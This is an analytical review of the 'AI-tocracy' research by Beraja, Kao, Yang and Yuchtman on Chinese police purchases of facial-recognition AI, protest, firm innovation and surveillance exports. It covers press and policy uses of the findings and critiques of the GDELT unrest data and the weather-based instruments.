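# Reception and critiques of Martin Beraja's AI-tocracy research

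## What the AI-tocracy study claims and how it tests it

Economists have long thought that autocracy is bad for innovation. New technology creates wealth and rivals outside a ruler's control, which gives the ruler a reason to hold it back. People who know that the state can take their company have less reason to build one. Corruption also draws talented people into pursuing favors. Douglass North and Barry Weingast, and later Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, did much to develop this view. MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* gives a popular version of it, in which resistance to innovation is the "Achilles' heel" of authoritarian regimes.

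Some cases have never fit this view well. The Soviet Union excelled in aerospace and imperial Germany in chemical engineering, and China, a one-party state, is now among the leading producers of commercial AI. *AI-tocracy* offers an explanation of the Chinese case that might also cover some of the others. The economists Martin Beraja of MIT, Andrew Kao and David Yang of Harvard, and Noam Yuchtman of the London School of Economics circulated it as a working paper from 2021 and published it in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023.

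In the working-paper version of *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2021) use the term for a situation in which AI helps an autocracy keep control and the autocracy's purchases advance AI. They give two conditions for this. The technology must strengthen the autocrat's hold on power, and the autocrat's demand for it must lead to new products beyond the ones the autocrat uses. When both conditions hold, the state buys tools of control, the purchases improve the domestic industry, and the industry can then sell the state better tools. For this cycle to last, it must outweigh the damage that autocracy ordinarily does to innovators.

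The second condition grew out of an earlier paper, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022). Facial-recognition algorithms need enormous numbers of faces, filmed from many angles, and the Chinese police have this footage. A firm that wins a police contract can work with the footage, then reuse the data, or an algorithm trained on it, in a product for shops. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared firms by whether their first police contract came from a prefecture (a Chinese administrative unit below the province) with many or few surveillance cameras per person. Over three years, the firms with camera-rich clients released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, a rise of 20.2% on the level before the contract, and about 2.9 more products for government.

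In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang used "algorithm spillover" to explain why police work did not reduce firms' commercial output, even though it took up engineers' time. The same algorithm serves both police and commercial customers, so a firm does not have to choose between them. The government-data paper ended with the question of whether surveillance states might innovate quickly in AI despite their repressive institutions. The AI-tocracy paper takes up two questions that the government-data paper had not examined: whether the police purchases helped the state control people, and whether politically motivated contracts would have the same commercial benefits.

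### The data

Beraja and colleagues measure unrest with GDELT, an automated database of events extracted from news reports around the world. It contains 9,267 such events in China between 2014 and 2020, of which about one in four are protests. The rest are demands, such as for a change of policy or leadership, and threats, such as to boycott. The average prefecture has 2.4 events per quarter, but the standard deviation is 18.5, so a few places in a few quarters account for much of the total. The Chinese state controls the media, but the researchers defend the news counts by arguing that censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest.

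To measure purchases, they used a Ministry of Finance database to collect 2,997,105 procurement contracts that Chinese governments at all levels issued between 2013 and 2019. They matched these to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition firms, drawn mainly from the company database Tianyancha. They define a public security contract as a purchase from one of these firms by the police or another body charged with security or surveillance. Such bodies include border control, "stability maintenance" offices and some "smart city" units. One example is a 2018 contract with a municipal police department in Heilongjiang, in the far northeast, for a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people.

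The article reports 28,023 public security contracts across 1,095 firms. Beraja's lecture slides in *Artificial Intelligence and Governments* give 10,677 contracts and do not explain the difference.

The authors measure innovation by counting the new software and major upgrades that Chinese firms must register with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. As a check, they searched their records for the 103 releases listed in the stock-market prospectus of Megvii, a large facial-recognition company, and found them all. They then labeled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network on the labels to sort the rest by intended customer and function. Its median accuracy was 98% for function and 72% for customer. The customer figure matters more because the claim about commercial spillovers depends on telling commercial products from government ones. As a precaution, the authors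 put software with no clear customer into a separate "general" category and left it out of the commercial count.

### From unrest to procurement

The first test is whether police buy more facial-recognition AI after unrest. The authors relate the number of unrest events in a prefecture in one quarter to the public security contracts it signs in the next, a lag that roughly matches the time a contract takes to go through. They compare each prefecture with itself over time and control for nationwide changes in each quarter, as well as for local income, population, government revenue and the AI the police already had.

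One standard deviation more unrest is associated with about 0.20 of a standard deviation more procurement. In counts, that is roughly 18 or 19 additional events, more than seven times the quarterly average, and about 0.7 of an additional contract, compared with an average of 1.7 per prefecture per quarter. The response is moderate and takes a lot of unrest to produce. The timing fits the study's interpretation, since procurement is only slightly higher in the quarters before unrest, jumps in the quarter after, and then fades.

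A hidden third factor could produce a correlation like this. For example, a local boom might bring in migrant workers, labor disputes and a larger police budget all at once. Unrest and purchases would then rise together without either causing the other, and the control variables would account for this only to the extent that they measure the boom. The authors therefore use local weather as an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts the suspected cause for unrelated reasons and so helps to isolate that cause's effect.

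Two imaginary prefectures illustrate the idea. People in both are restless on a day when protests are breaking out elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm keeps people at home in one prefecture, while the other stays dry and has a demonstration. The storm had nothing to do with either police budget, so if the dry prefecture buys more facial recognition in the next quarter, the demonstration may well be the reason.

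Good weather will not produce a march when nobody has a grievance, and the authors report that weather alone does not strongly predict local unrest. They therefore combine weather with an indicator of unrest elsewhere, so that weather counts for more on days when at least one other prefecture has an event. They start with 18 weather variables, from rainfall to visibility, which can combine with one another and with this indicator. A researcher choosing by hand among so many candidate predictors could easily find one that worked by luck, so the authors use LASSO, a statistical method that selects a few useful predictors from many. The top predictor it selects is thunder combined with unrest elsewhere. The authors then add up the daily predictions by quarter and test whether the unrest predicted by weather also leads to procurement.

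The effect also appears in the weather-based estimates, which are larger than the simple one, at 0.35 to 0.38. The authors suggest that errors in the news counts may bias the simple estimate toward zero, or that weather may affect whether unrest occurs mostly in places that own little AI and have more left to buy. The result also depends on how the procedure randomly splits the data. Across 100 different random splits, the median estimate was 0.24, much closer to the simple one. A reader who wants a single figure is probably safer with 0.2 than with 0.38.

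All of this depends on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that an instrument affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. To support this assumption, the authors ran LASSO on the weather variables without the unrest indicator and found none that predicted procurement.

They also looked for signs that the police meant to use the AI they bought. After unrest, the same agencies bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the video that the algorithms need. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits were assigned to desk jobs instead of patrols. A department buying software for show would have had little reason to change its staffing.

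### From procurement to less unrest

It is harder to establish whether the technology suppresses unrest. Police buy AI where there is unrest, and unrest tends to persist from one quarter to the next, so a simple comparison might well show more unrest in places with more AI even if the AI were suppressing much of it. To address this, Beraja and colleagues test whether weather that favors protest is followed by less protest in places where the police already own more AI.

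Their regression predicts unrest from three things: how conducive the weather is (the LASSO prediction from the first test), how much AI the local police had accumulated by the previous quarter, and the product of the two. All are in standard deviations. Write W for the weather and S for the stock of police AI, with zero meaning the average. Leaving out the controls, the first set of estimates is:

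unrest = 0.918 × W − 0.008 × S − 0.227 × W × S

Collecting the terms in W shows that one additional standard deviation of protest-friendly weather has an effect of 0.918 − 0.227 × S. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, S is zero and the effect is 0.918. In a prefecture one standard deviation above the average, the effect is 0.691. The drop of 0.227 is about a quarter of 0.918, which is the basis for the paper's statement that AI cuts the effect of such weather by one-quarter. At two standard deviations above the average, the effect is 0.464, or about half of 0.918.

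This finding is about how strongly unrest responds to weather. It does not mean that AI reduces unrest by a quarter. In a three-month period with average weather, the same additional stock of AI is associated with only 0.008 of a standard deviation less unrest, or about 0.15 of an event. The linear equation even implies that more AI raises unrest when the weather is bad for protest, though the authors note that this part of the pattern is not statistically significant.

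The estimate of 0.227 is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.115, and it just misses statistical significance at the conventional 5% level. In the two versions that control for population, the coefficient is about 0.27 and is significant at that level. By the field's usual standards, this evidence is suggestive, and it is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases.

The result is stronger when the authors count AI and cameras jointly, with coefficients of 0.911 and −0.569. These imply a 62% reduction in the effect of the weather, though the authors describe it as cutting the effect in half. Cameras without the AI have no such effect, as one would expect if the software causes the reduction.

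Even if the weather is close to random, prefectures that buy a lot of police AI may differ from their neighbors in other ways that keep people off the streets. If the explanation were a competent government that likes new technology, AI bought by schools, hospitals and public banks should show the same pattern, but its coefficient is −0.044 and indistinguishable from zero. Past unrest could also change how a place responds to the weather, through exhaustion or a wider crackdown, but the study found no similar pattern when it replaced AI with past unrest. Controlling for police hiring barely changes the estimate, and the career incentives of local leaders do not explain it either. These checks cover the most obvious alternative explanations, although a crackdown can take many forms besides hiring police.

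### From police contracts to new software

The other half of the loop concerns firms. To test it, the authors need contracts that the state issued for political control, but the state never gives that purpose in a contract. They therefore classify a public security contract as "politically motivated" if it was issued after a quarter in which the prefecture had above-median unrest. They acknowledge that they do not observe the motive itself.

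They compare each firm's software output before and after its first such contract, removing trends common to all firms. They use only first contracts because firms may win later ones based on how the first went. Two years after the contract, the average firm has produced about 10 more products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these are commercial, three or four are for government, and the rest have no clear customer. Before winning a contract, these firms were not already increasing their output faster than other firms. When they identify restless quarters from weather-based predictions instead of recorded events, the gain is about nine products.

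Winning any government contract in a city with unrest might help a firm, for instance by giving it friends in office. "AI-tocracy" therefore also compares police contracts with contracts from other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, in places with similar unrest. Police contracts are followed by about 9.8 more products over two years, but this result is more fragile than the headline figure. After controlling for the size of the firm and the value of the contract, the gap falls to 4.0 with a standard error of 3.8, which is compatible with no difference. In the version based on weather, it falls to 4.1 and remains statistically significant. The authors consider this control too strict because money is one way a contract helps a firm. That is a fair objection, but it leaves some doubt about how much of the gain comes from police data and how much from a larger payment.

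"AI-tocracy" also compares police contracts that followed unrest with police contracts that did not. Firms produce at least as much commercial software after the first kind, which suggests that political work does not distract them from commercial work. Unrest seems to matter to the industry mainly because it prompts the police to buy, and those purchases help a firm about as much as any other police purchase would.

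The study uses exports as a test of quality, since a firm that can sell abroad is presumably making something competitive. The authors found 176 export deals among their firms, using press reports and a bibliography on AI surveillance from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Firms with a politically motivated contract were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from a non-security agency in a place with similar unrest. The authors call this a tripling, but only 1% of the firms with politically motivated contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021. The estimated rise is larger than that share, presumably because the regression gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries. In a separate study, the same four authors examine where Chinese surveillance technology is exported.

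The winners' gains could still mean losses for other firms, if the winners hire away the best engineers or take their rivals' customers. The authors looked at firms that never won a contract but were in places with unrest, near a winner, or owned by the same parent company as a winner. They found no significant losses in any of these groups and some gains, including about 1.4 more commercial products at sister companies. They describe these tests as not absolutely conclusive.

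### The limits the authors state

Much of the article's caution is in its footnotes. In one that qualifies the title, Beraja and colleagues say that AI supplies *a component* of the state's coercive power and that repression explains *part* of China's rise in AI. They do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, at least so far, or that Chinese AI rests mainly on repression. They also do not estimate how large either part is.

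"AI-tocracy" also does not claim that the loop must continue. Other autocratic practices, such as expropriating successful firms, could cancel it out. Beraja told MIT News that the study does not contradict the research linking democracy to faster growth. It identifies one way an autocracy can grow more than it otherwise would.

The authors explain in a footnote that "frontier innovation" is their shorthand for new products in a frontier technology, and that most of these are small inventions rather than breakthroughs. A new version of a shop's face-matching program counts. The results hold when the authors drop minor updates and when they keep only video-based recognition, the hardest kind, but a count of registered products cannot show that Chinese firms advanced the science.

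The authors expect that many technologies would not produce such a loop, because most inventions do little to help a ruler stay in power. They also point out that state demand drives innovation in democracies, through bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Israeli military. Because every firm in the data works on facial recognition, the study cannot measure any losses the boom caused in other fields, for example if police money drew engineers away from medical imaging or machine translation.

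## How the press and policy writers used the findings on surveillance and its export

Readers who take the AI-tocracy paper as a warning usually combine it with a second paper by the same four economists, on who buys surveillance AI from China. Rulers who want to prevent protests have always needed police and soldiers, who cost money and may refuse orders. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where soldiers sent to take over the National Assembly did not fire on the unarmed people who pushed them back. Facial recognition can provide part of the deterrent with fewer people who could refuse. Together, the two papers suggest that if police purchases in China also make Chinese firms better at this technology, those firms will have a good product to offer other governments, and governments facing protests may be the most eager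 to buy it.

Olvera (2024) draws on both papers in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In the article, Martin Beraja says autocracies "may end up looking less violent" because they can deter unrest before it starts. Foreign observers who judge a regime by its crackdowns would then miss much of the repression. AI surveillance would do harm even if it only helped many autocracies last a little longer, without deciding the fate of any single country. This would be especially bad if ordinary trade brought it about, since Western governments long expected trade to spread democracy.

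### Coverage of the AI-tocracy paper

The boldest headline was *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, which ran in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2023. In the article, Laursen writes more carefully that buying more facial recognition "predicts less future unrest", but this still goes beyond the economists' result, which concerns only how strongly unrest responds to weather that favors protest.

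Laursen also reports Noam Yuchtman's doubts about how much autocracy helps AI innovation. Yuchtman says that autocracy can drive away inventive people and foreign investors, and that it is unclear how far progress in facial recognition carries over to other kinds of AI.

MIT News used a milder headline, and the line beneath it attributes the findings to the researchers. The article also quotes their admission that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest, but the next paragraph describes facial recognition as "reducing further protest levels" without qualification.

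Some of this certainty comes from the authors. Their abstract, which Kao reproduces on a personal website, says that procurement "indeed suppresses subsequent unrest". It then says that the results "suggest the possibility" of sustained AI innovation in China, and describes the loop. MIT News quotes the description but omits the words about possibility. Harvard Magazine extended the findings beyond China with its headline about "Authoritarian Regimes", although all the firms and police forces in the data are Chinese.

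### What the export study found

*Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the research team's own attempt to look beyond China. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, released the first full version in January 2023, and the National Bureau of Economic Research released another that September. Beraja and colleagues revised the paper again in April 2025. As of May 2026 no journal had published it, and Kao listed it as a working paper that the *American Economic Review* had invited the authors to resubmit. The figures below come from the 2025 version except where noted.

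The data start with the bibliography of Steven Feldstein's 2019 report on AI surveillance for the Carnegie Endowment. The economists confirmed that 313 of its 1,300 entries described cross-border deals. Searching the websites and press coverage of every company in the report brought the total to 1,377 deals, and a search covering 2,878 companies in the financial database Capital IQ raised it to 1,636. Software picked out the likely deals and research assistants checked them. The deals date from 2008 to 2021 and link 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China, the largest exporter, accounts for 250 deals, about 15% of the total, and the United States for 215. Commenting on the study in a newsletter, Rinesi called China's position more a "relative advantage vs the US" than a "monopoly", which seems right.

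Because a large exporter sells a lot of most things, the researchers test whether surveillance AI is special by comparing it with other "frontier technologies", such as robotics and genomics, among the 100 largest economies. For each technology and each pair of countries, they record only whether the first country sells it to the second at all. After they account for national income and distance, China is about as likely as other exporters to sell the other technologies to a given country. Its lead over other exporters is about 47 percentage points larger in surveillance AI than in the other technologies. The United States has the next-largest advantage, more than 10 points smaller.

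The study then turns to the buyers, comparing mature democracies with "weak democracies and autocracies", which it defines as countries with a Polity score below 6. (Polity rates political systems from −10 to 10. Several of the paper's tables use a cut-off of 7 instead.) The raw counts may surprise anyone who knows the study from its headlines:

| Average surveillance AI deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
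|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies make more than twice as many surveillance AI deals as weak democracies and autocracies. They are also richer and buy more technology in general, so the paper's claim is about imports of surveillance AI relative to other technology. At a given level of income and distance, weak democracies and autocracies are 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import another frontier technology from a given exporter. For surveillance AI, the gap is 3.3 points narrower, at half a point. They therefore import surveillance AI about as often as comparable mature democracies do, but import other frontier technology less often. The abstract's statement that they are "more likely to import surveillance AI" should be read in this relative sense.

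The result for Chinese exports is stronger. China is about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a comparable mature democracy, with a standard error of 10 points, and shows no such difference for the other technologies. The corresponding US figure is close to zero. Chinese aid doesn't explain the pattern, since controlling for it barely changes the estimate. Of 167 other characteristics of the importing countries, each tested in place of political system, a few, such as a large labor force or high energy production, also predict purchases from China, but political system is among the strongest predictors.

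The third finding is that, among weak democracies and autocracies, one standard deviation more unrest goes with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a Chinese surveillance AI deal in the same year. The simplest estimate just misses significance at the 5% level, and the estimates that allow each country its own trend just reach it. No similar pattern appears in mature democracies, in purchases from the United States, or in Chinese construction and infrastructure investment. One does appear in purchases of Chinese arms, which fits the paper's argument that these governments are seeking means of control.

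The abstract describes the purchases as "following domestic unrest", but they rise in the same calendar year as the unrest and do not rise in the year after. Annual data cannot show whether the unrest in a given year came before the purchases or after them. The measure of unrest is also very broad, covering 18.4 million news events worldwide in categories that include investigations, rejections and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

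The final analysis covers elections in the importing countries, using an index of election quality based on factors including harassment of the opposition, media bias and violence. Among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, election quality fell more between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in these purchases is associated with a fall of about 0.56 on the index, which is nearly as large as the typical spread among these countries. Purchases from the United States are associated with a decline of similar size, though that estimate is much less precise. Mature democracies show no clear decline.

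The authors do not claim that the technology caused any of this. They think the purchases and the worse elections both result from a government's move toward tighter control.

They also report that only 1 of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers. They acknowledge that the sample is small. If chance had determined which six of the 44 countries democratized, at most one would have been a heavy importer about one time in nine.

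### How far to trust the deal counts

Every surveillance AI deal counts once, whatever its size. A security system that the German company Bosch supplied for the Hong Kong–Zhuhai–Macao Bridge has the same weight as a "safe city" project by the Chinese company Huawei in Laos. The authors know the price of only about 5% of the deals. Among those, the median is $22.5 million for Chinese exports and $21.5 million for the rest, but this similarity is reassuring only if the other 95% follow the same pattern. Measuring whether two countries trade at all avoids giving extra weight to a long run of small contracts, but it also treats a pilot project the same as a national system.

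The comparison with other technologies also has a weakness. Customs statistics have no category for AI, so the AI figures come from press releases and news stories, while the figures for everything else come from official trade data. The 16 product codes for frontier technology are also broad, and one of them, code 781, covers passenger cars. The authors acknowledge the comparability problem. It affects their first finding more than the tilt of China's AI exports toward autocracies, which they do not find in any of the other technologies individually.

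The Carnegie report was written to draw attention to surveillance states, so its list of companies may lean toward those that sell to such states. Beraja and his coauthors added the Capital IQ companies to address this, but these supplied only 259 of the 1,636 deals, and the other 84% or so still come from companies in the Carnegie report. The results also hold when they use only the deals in Carnegie's own sources. This rules out the added deals as the cause of the findings, but testing for bias in Carnegie's list would require leaving its companies out.

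A related worry is that American firms may not announce their sales to autocracies. The authors reply with an American press release about a deal in Kuwait, and they show that China's lead over the rest of the world looks much the same when the United States is excluded. This answers the worry well for China's lead, but it cannot settle whether American exports go disproportionately to autocracies, because the unannounced sales would be the ones that showed it.

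They also considered whether American firms had simply withdrawn from these markets. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced restrictions on sales, the first of them in 2018. Limiting the analysis to earlier deals removes more than half the sample. China's tilt toward weak democracies and autocracies then falls from 22 to about 17 percentage points and is no longer significant at the 5% level. American exports already tilted toward mature democracies in those years, so the restrictions are unlikely to explain the contrast between the two countries.

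The figures also differ between versions. The introduction to the Brookings paper gives 201 Chinese facial-recognition deals and 128 American ones, a lead of 57%. The 2025 introduction gives 250 and 215, a lead of 16%, and calls them "surveillance AI" deals. The Brookings paper also contains this second pair, which Knight (2023), in the WIRED article *China Is the World's Biggest Face Recognition Dealer*, takes to cover "some form of AI". If so, a good part of the main analysis concerns AI other than facial recognition.

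The number of countries that buy from the United States rose from 48 to 57 between versions, while the number that buy from China stayed at 83. That is about 1.5 times as many, but the authors kept the phrase "roughly twice as many". A reader of a New Zealand reprint of one of their articles sarcastically congratulated MIT, Harvard and Oxford on the arithmetic.

These problems give little reason to doubt that China sells a lot of surveillance technology to undemocratic governments, but they make the exact size of its lead, and of its political tilt, less certain than it appears from the coefficients.

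### The authors' case for regulating the trade

Beraja and his coauthors base their policy argument on an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A Chinese firm and a foreign government may both be pleased with a sale, but the citizens who lose the freedom to protest had no part in it. In *Exporting Autocracy via Trade in AI*, an early outline for Brookings, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2022) recommended treating the technology like weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and called for international standards.

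The 2023 paper also compares surveillance AI exports to child labor and pollution. Some of the harm comes before the sale, as with goods made by children, because firms trained their algorithms on data the state collected for repression. Other harm comes when the buyer uses the product, which is the comparison with pollution. The authors add that governments would have to design such rules carefully and be able to commit credibly to enforcing them.

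These comparisons would lead to different rules, and the authors do not choose among them. Dual-use controls usually require exporters to get a license from their own government, so here they would depend on China restricting its own firms. Rules against child labor often rely on buyers refusing the goods, but the most worrying buyers in this market want the product because it helps them control people.

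Mature democracies could still refuse to buy. According to the Brookings paper, 55% of China's deals are with them, although the averages in its table imply about 43%, perhaps because the two figures cover different samples. Either way, Chinese firms would lose a lot of business if these countries refused. But this might not reduce the firms' sales to autocracies, and might even make them try harder to sell there.

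Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman brought the proposal to a wider audience in a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers. They call for "tighter AI trade regulation" and repeat the three comparisons, but tell readers not to interpret the findings as the causal impact of AI on institutions. The summary that Project Syndicate put under the title contradicts this by saying that they "conclude" that China's exports "are eroding democratic institutions".

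A version for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, has a similar problem. In the Project Syndicate text, China's integration with the developing world "may do precisely the opposite" of spreading democracy, but in the summary of *China is Exporting its AI Surveillance State*, it "appears to be doing precisely the opposite". A policymaker who read only the summaries would find a causal claim that the study does not make.

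### Uses in arguments about export controls and democracy

WIRED's article shows how quickly the export study entered the debate over controls. Alexandra Seymour, then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Knight that the study "bolsters the case" for setting limits on the technology. Seymour suggested that further measures might include sanctions on countries that import the technology, and said the United States should also regulate facial recognition at home and offer alternatives abroad. The study supports the premise that China is a major supplier to undemocratic governments, but it does not examine how those governments would respond to sanctions.

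David Yang was more skeptical of the existing controls. He told Knight that recent American restrictions aimed to stop China from developing new capabilities, while Chinese firms already had a full range of surveillance tools to sell. In the same article, Beraja said that the exports "may kind of flip" countries toward autocracy when they could have become more democratic. Later versions of the paper are more guarded about this causal hypothesis.

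Olvera's article uses the research to argue for export controls and investment screening, among other measures. Olvera handles the evidence better than most, acknowledging that the data cannot show whether surveillance AI speeds up democratic decline or whether leaders who are already dismantling democracy seek it out. Beraja adds in the article that the measures must actually hurt repressive leaders, a condition that advocates of controls should keep. Symbolic sanctions will do little to a regime that hardly trades with the countries imposing them.

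The AI-tocracy paper reached democracy promotion groups partly through MIT's press coverage. In July 2023 Democracy Digest, a blog on democracy assistance, reported that China had "been successful at limiting protest", a phrase from the MIT News article. The post left out the authors' admission that they could not directly estimate the effect. It also quoted Christopher Walker of the National Endowment for Democracy, an American organization that funds democracy groups abroad, on the dangers of government data collection. Walker was introducing a separate series of essays, so the quotation is not evidence that the Endowment relied on the study.

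Other documents make similar arguments without drawing on the export paper. A Brookings policy brief (2022) warned about Chinese dominance in surveillance exports seven months before the paper's first full version, arguing that Chinese firms design their products for the party-state's political needs and face few ethical obstacles. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, written for the National Endowment for Democracy, Feldstein (2022) argued more broadly that unregulated AI surveillance threatens the rule of law in open societies as well as autocracies. Feldstein also compiled the Carnegie bibliography from which the economists built their data, so any agreement between his work and the export paper about where the technology has spread rests partly on the same evidence.

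Tokson's 2025 article in the legal publication Lawfare uses the research to argue for stronger judicial oversight of AI camera networks and strict limits on police robots in the United States. As evidence, Tokson writes that fewer people protest when public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance, in a sentence that closely follows one in Olvera's article. The article also repeats Beraja's remark about regimes looking less violent. Tokson calls the evidence "early", but presents a finding about protests and weather in Chinese prefectures as a general statement about police and protest, and uses it to support rules for cities like Chicago and New York.

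The export study doesn't test export controls, so none of these uses can draw on such a test. Its comparison of deals before and after the American corporate bans comes closest, but the authors designed it to check whether the bans explained the trade pattern. A test of export controls would follow governments that lost access to a supplier, to see whether they bought the technology elsewhere or went without. The American results give some reason to expect that they would buy it elsewhere. Weak democracies and autocracies also bought surveillance AI from the United States as their elections deteriorated, and the authors conclude that regimes seeking tighter control can find the technology in more than one country.

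## Whether the data and methods support the causal claims

Nobody seems to have published a reanalysis of *AI-tocracy*, although Yuchtman, Beraja and colleagues (2023) put the data and code in a public archive, the Harvard Dataverse. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, applied an AI-assisted replication workflow to 384 studies, all from three political science journals. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, had teams reanalyze articles from leading journals in both fields, but it is unclear whether *AI-tocracy* was one of them. Only 15 of those teams' reports used any new data, so a similar reanalysis of *AI-tocracy* would probably check the code and the control variables but keep the same counts of unrest.

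The published criticism relevant to the article therefore concerns its research tools and was written about other studies. Whether it applies here depends on how Beraja and colleagues used those tools.

### What the unrest counts miss

GDELT, the news database behind the unrest counts, records many events that never happened. *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* (Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues, 2022) reports that people who read the stories behind 1,000 of its supposed protest events in six European countries could confirm only 448. Some of the web pages had vanished, but many stories did not mention a protest, and others were about a protest somewhere else. For example, GDELT had assigned many protests in Hong Kong to the United Kingdom. Hong Kong had huge protests in 2014 and 2019, and any that GDELT placed in Beijing or Shenzhen would count as unrest in those cities.

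Software can probably identify protests more easily than threats or demands, which it has to recognize from the wording of a report. Threats make up about 45% of the unrest in *AI-tocracy*, and demands about 30%. Brandt and Sianan (2025), in *Measurement of event data from text*, give the example of a prime minister who "attacked" an opponent in a debate, which a program can mistake for physical conflict. Machine translation adds errors too.

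Mistakes like these may be less damaging than they seem, because random errors in a count of unrest tend to hide a relationship with police purchases rather than create one. Hoffmann and colleagues tried to train programs to identify the false events using GDELT's own variables and failed, which suggests that the errors follow no strong pattern, at least in Europe.

The events that GDELT leaves out are a bigger problem. Zhang and Pan (2019) used machine learning to find protests in posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. For the first half of 2016, they found 10,499 protests, two activists who collected posts by hand listed 11,085, and GDELT had 299. Zhang and Pan think GDELT's low count probably reflects Chinese limits on reporting. Göbel and Steinhardt (2022), in *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy*, compiled records of 3,107 protests in Guangzhou, Shanghai and Chongqing from social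 media, dissident websites and the news. International media, including outlets in Hong Kong and Taiwan, had covered about 3% of them, and mainland media about 1%. Coverage of smaller places is probably worse.

Journalists choose which protests to cover, so the 3% sample is not representative. In Göbel and Steinhardt's data, the odds that international media covered a protest were about 14 times higher if at least 500 people took part, and more than three times higher if the authorities used coercion. This matters for the claim that AI suppresses unrest, because if cameras let the police deal with a protest without open force, foreign journalists become less likely to report it, and the count falls even though the protest took place.

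Censorship could create the same illusion. Suppose two prefectures each have 20 more protests than usual in a quarter of fine weather. News reports cover four of the extra protests in one prefecture, but only three in the other, where the police own more AI and the propaganda office is also stricter. The regression would then show a 25% weaker response to the weather where the police own more AI, which is about the size of the published effect, even though the AI prevented no protests. Comparing each prefecture with itself over time does not solve this, because it removes constant differences in the number of reports, not differences in the share of protests that journalists report. The bias could also go in the opposite direction, since rich cities may have both more police AI and more journalists.

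Besides arguing that censors generally tolerate reports of local unrest, Beraja and colleagues compared their counts with those from other sources, such as the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, and found very similar levels. This is weak evidence that their counts are reliable, because both sources may miss the same protests. Göbel and Steinhardt found that a group of international media, including Radio Free Asia's Chinese service, together captured 3% of protests. Similar overall levels also don't show whether the missing share is larger where the police have more AI.

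"AI-tocracy" gives a better reply to the censorship objection when it reports similar results for protests, demands and threats. These differ in political sensitivity, so censorship would be expected to affect their results differently. The similarity is evidence against selective censorship, but not against a local government suppressing all bad news at once.

The obvious next step is to rerun the analysis with protests from social media, but neither Zhang and Pan's data nor the China Dissent Monitor covers 2018 and 2019, when the police had accumulated the most AI in the study. Zhang and Pan's data end in mid-2017. The China Dissent Monitor, a project of the American organization Freedom House, has collected nearly 14,000 protest events since June 2022.

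### Whether the weather isolates the effect of unrest

The weather-based estimates of Beraja and colleagues are valid only if weather affects police purchases solely through unrest. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, rain, go away*, argues that no study using weather in this way can take that for granted. Social scientists have used weather to isolate the effects of elections, cinema audiences, protests and much else. If weather changes all of these, it can affect almost any outcome in several ways, and each new study that uses it successfully gives a reason to doubt the others.

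Mellon reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to weather. Weather could affect an outcome through these other variables, and many of these routes are strong enough to overturn published results. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed an earlier draft, which had 137 variables, in *Piranhas in the rain* (2020). *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science* (2023), a review of more than 60 replicated studies, argues more mildly that weather may be close to random, but that it is harder to argue that it affects the outcome only through the cause a researcher is studying.

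Weather could also affect police procurement in other ways. A storm can knock out cameras, which the police then replace along with the software. A flood can lead a "smart city" office to buy an emergency command system, and the study counts such offices as public security buyers. A bad harvest can reduce the tax revenue that pays for police equipment. Beraja and colleagues recognize the general problem and control for local income and government revenue, which hardly changes their estimate.

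The main defense in "AI-tocracy" is that the instrument combines local weather with unrest elsewhere in China, and storm damage to cameras doesn't depend on protests in another province. Without the information on unrest elsewhere, LASSO selected no weather variable as a predictor of procurement.

This is a good but incomplete answer to the problem of broken cameras. One of LASSO's top three predictors of unrest is thunder combined with visibility, so part of the instrument is weather alone, with no information about unrest elsewhere. LASSO also drops predictors that are too weak to be useful, so its failure to select any does not prove that weather has no direct effect on procurement. *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (2023) discusses checks that look for effects where there should be none. One such check could test whether the full instrument also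 predicts AI purchases by hospitals, which have no obvious reason to respond to a demonstration.

Neighboring places have similar weather and often have similar economic trends. Lind shows in *Spurious Weather Effects* that the two can line up by accident, even in studies that follow the same places over time. Standard tests found a nonexistent effect in up to 99% of Lind's simulations. This could happen in China, where thunder is more common in the south and regions have grown at different rates. *AI-tocracy* uses weather records from only 260 stations for its 344 prefectures, so some neighbors have identical records, but its standard errors treat each prefecture as a separate case. The paper checks that its results for firms hold if each province follows its own path over time, but its main procurement tables include no such check.

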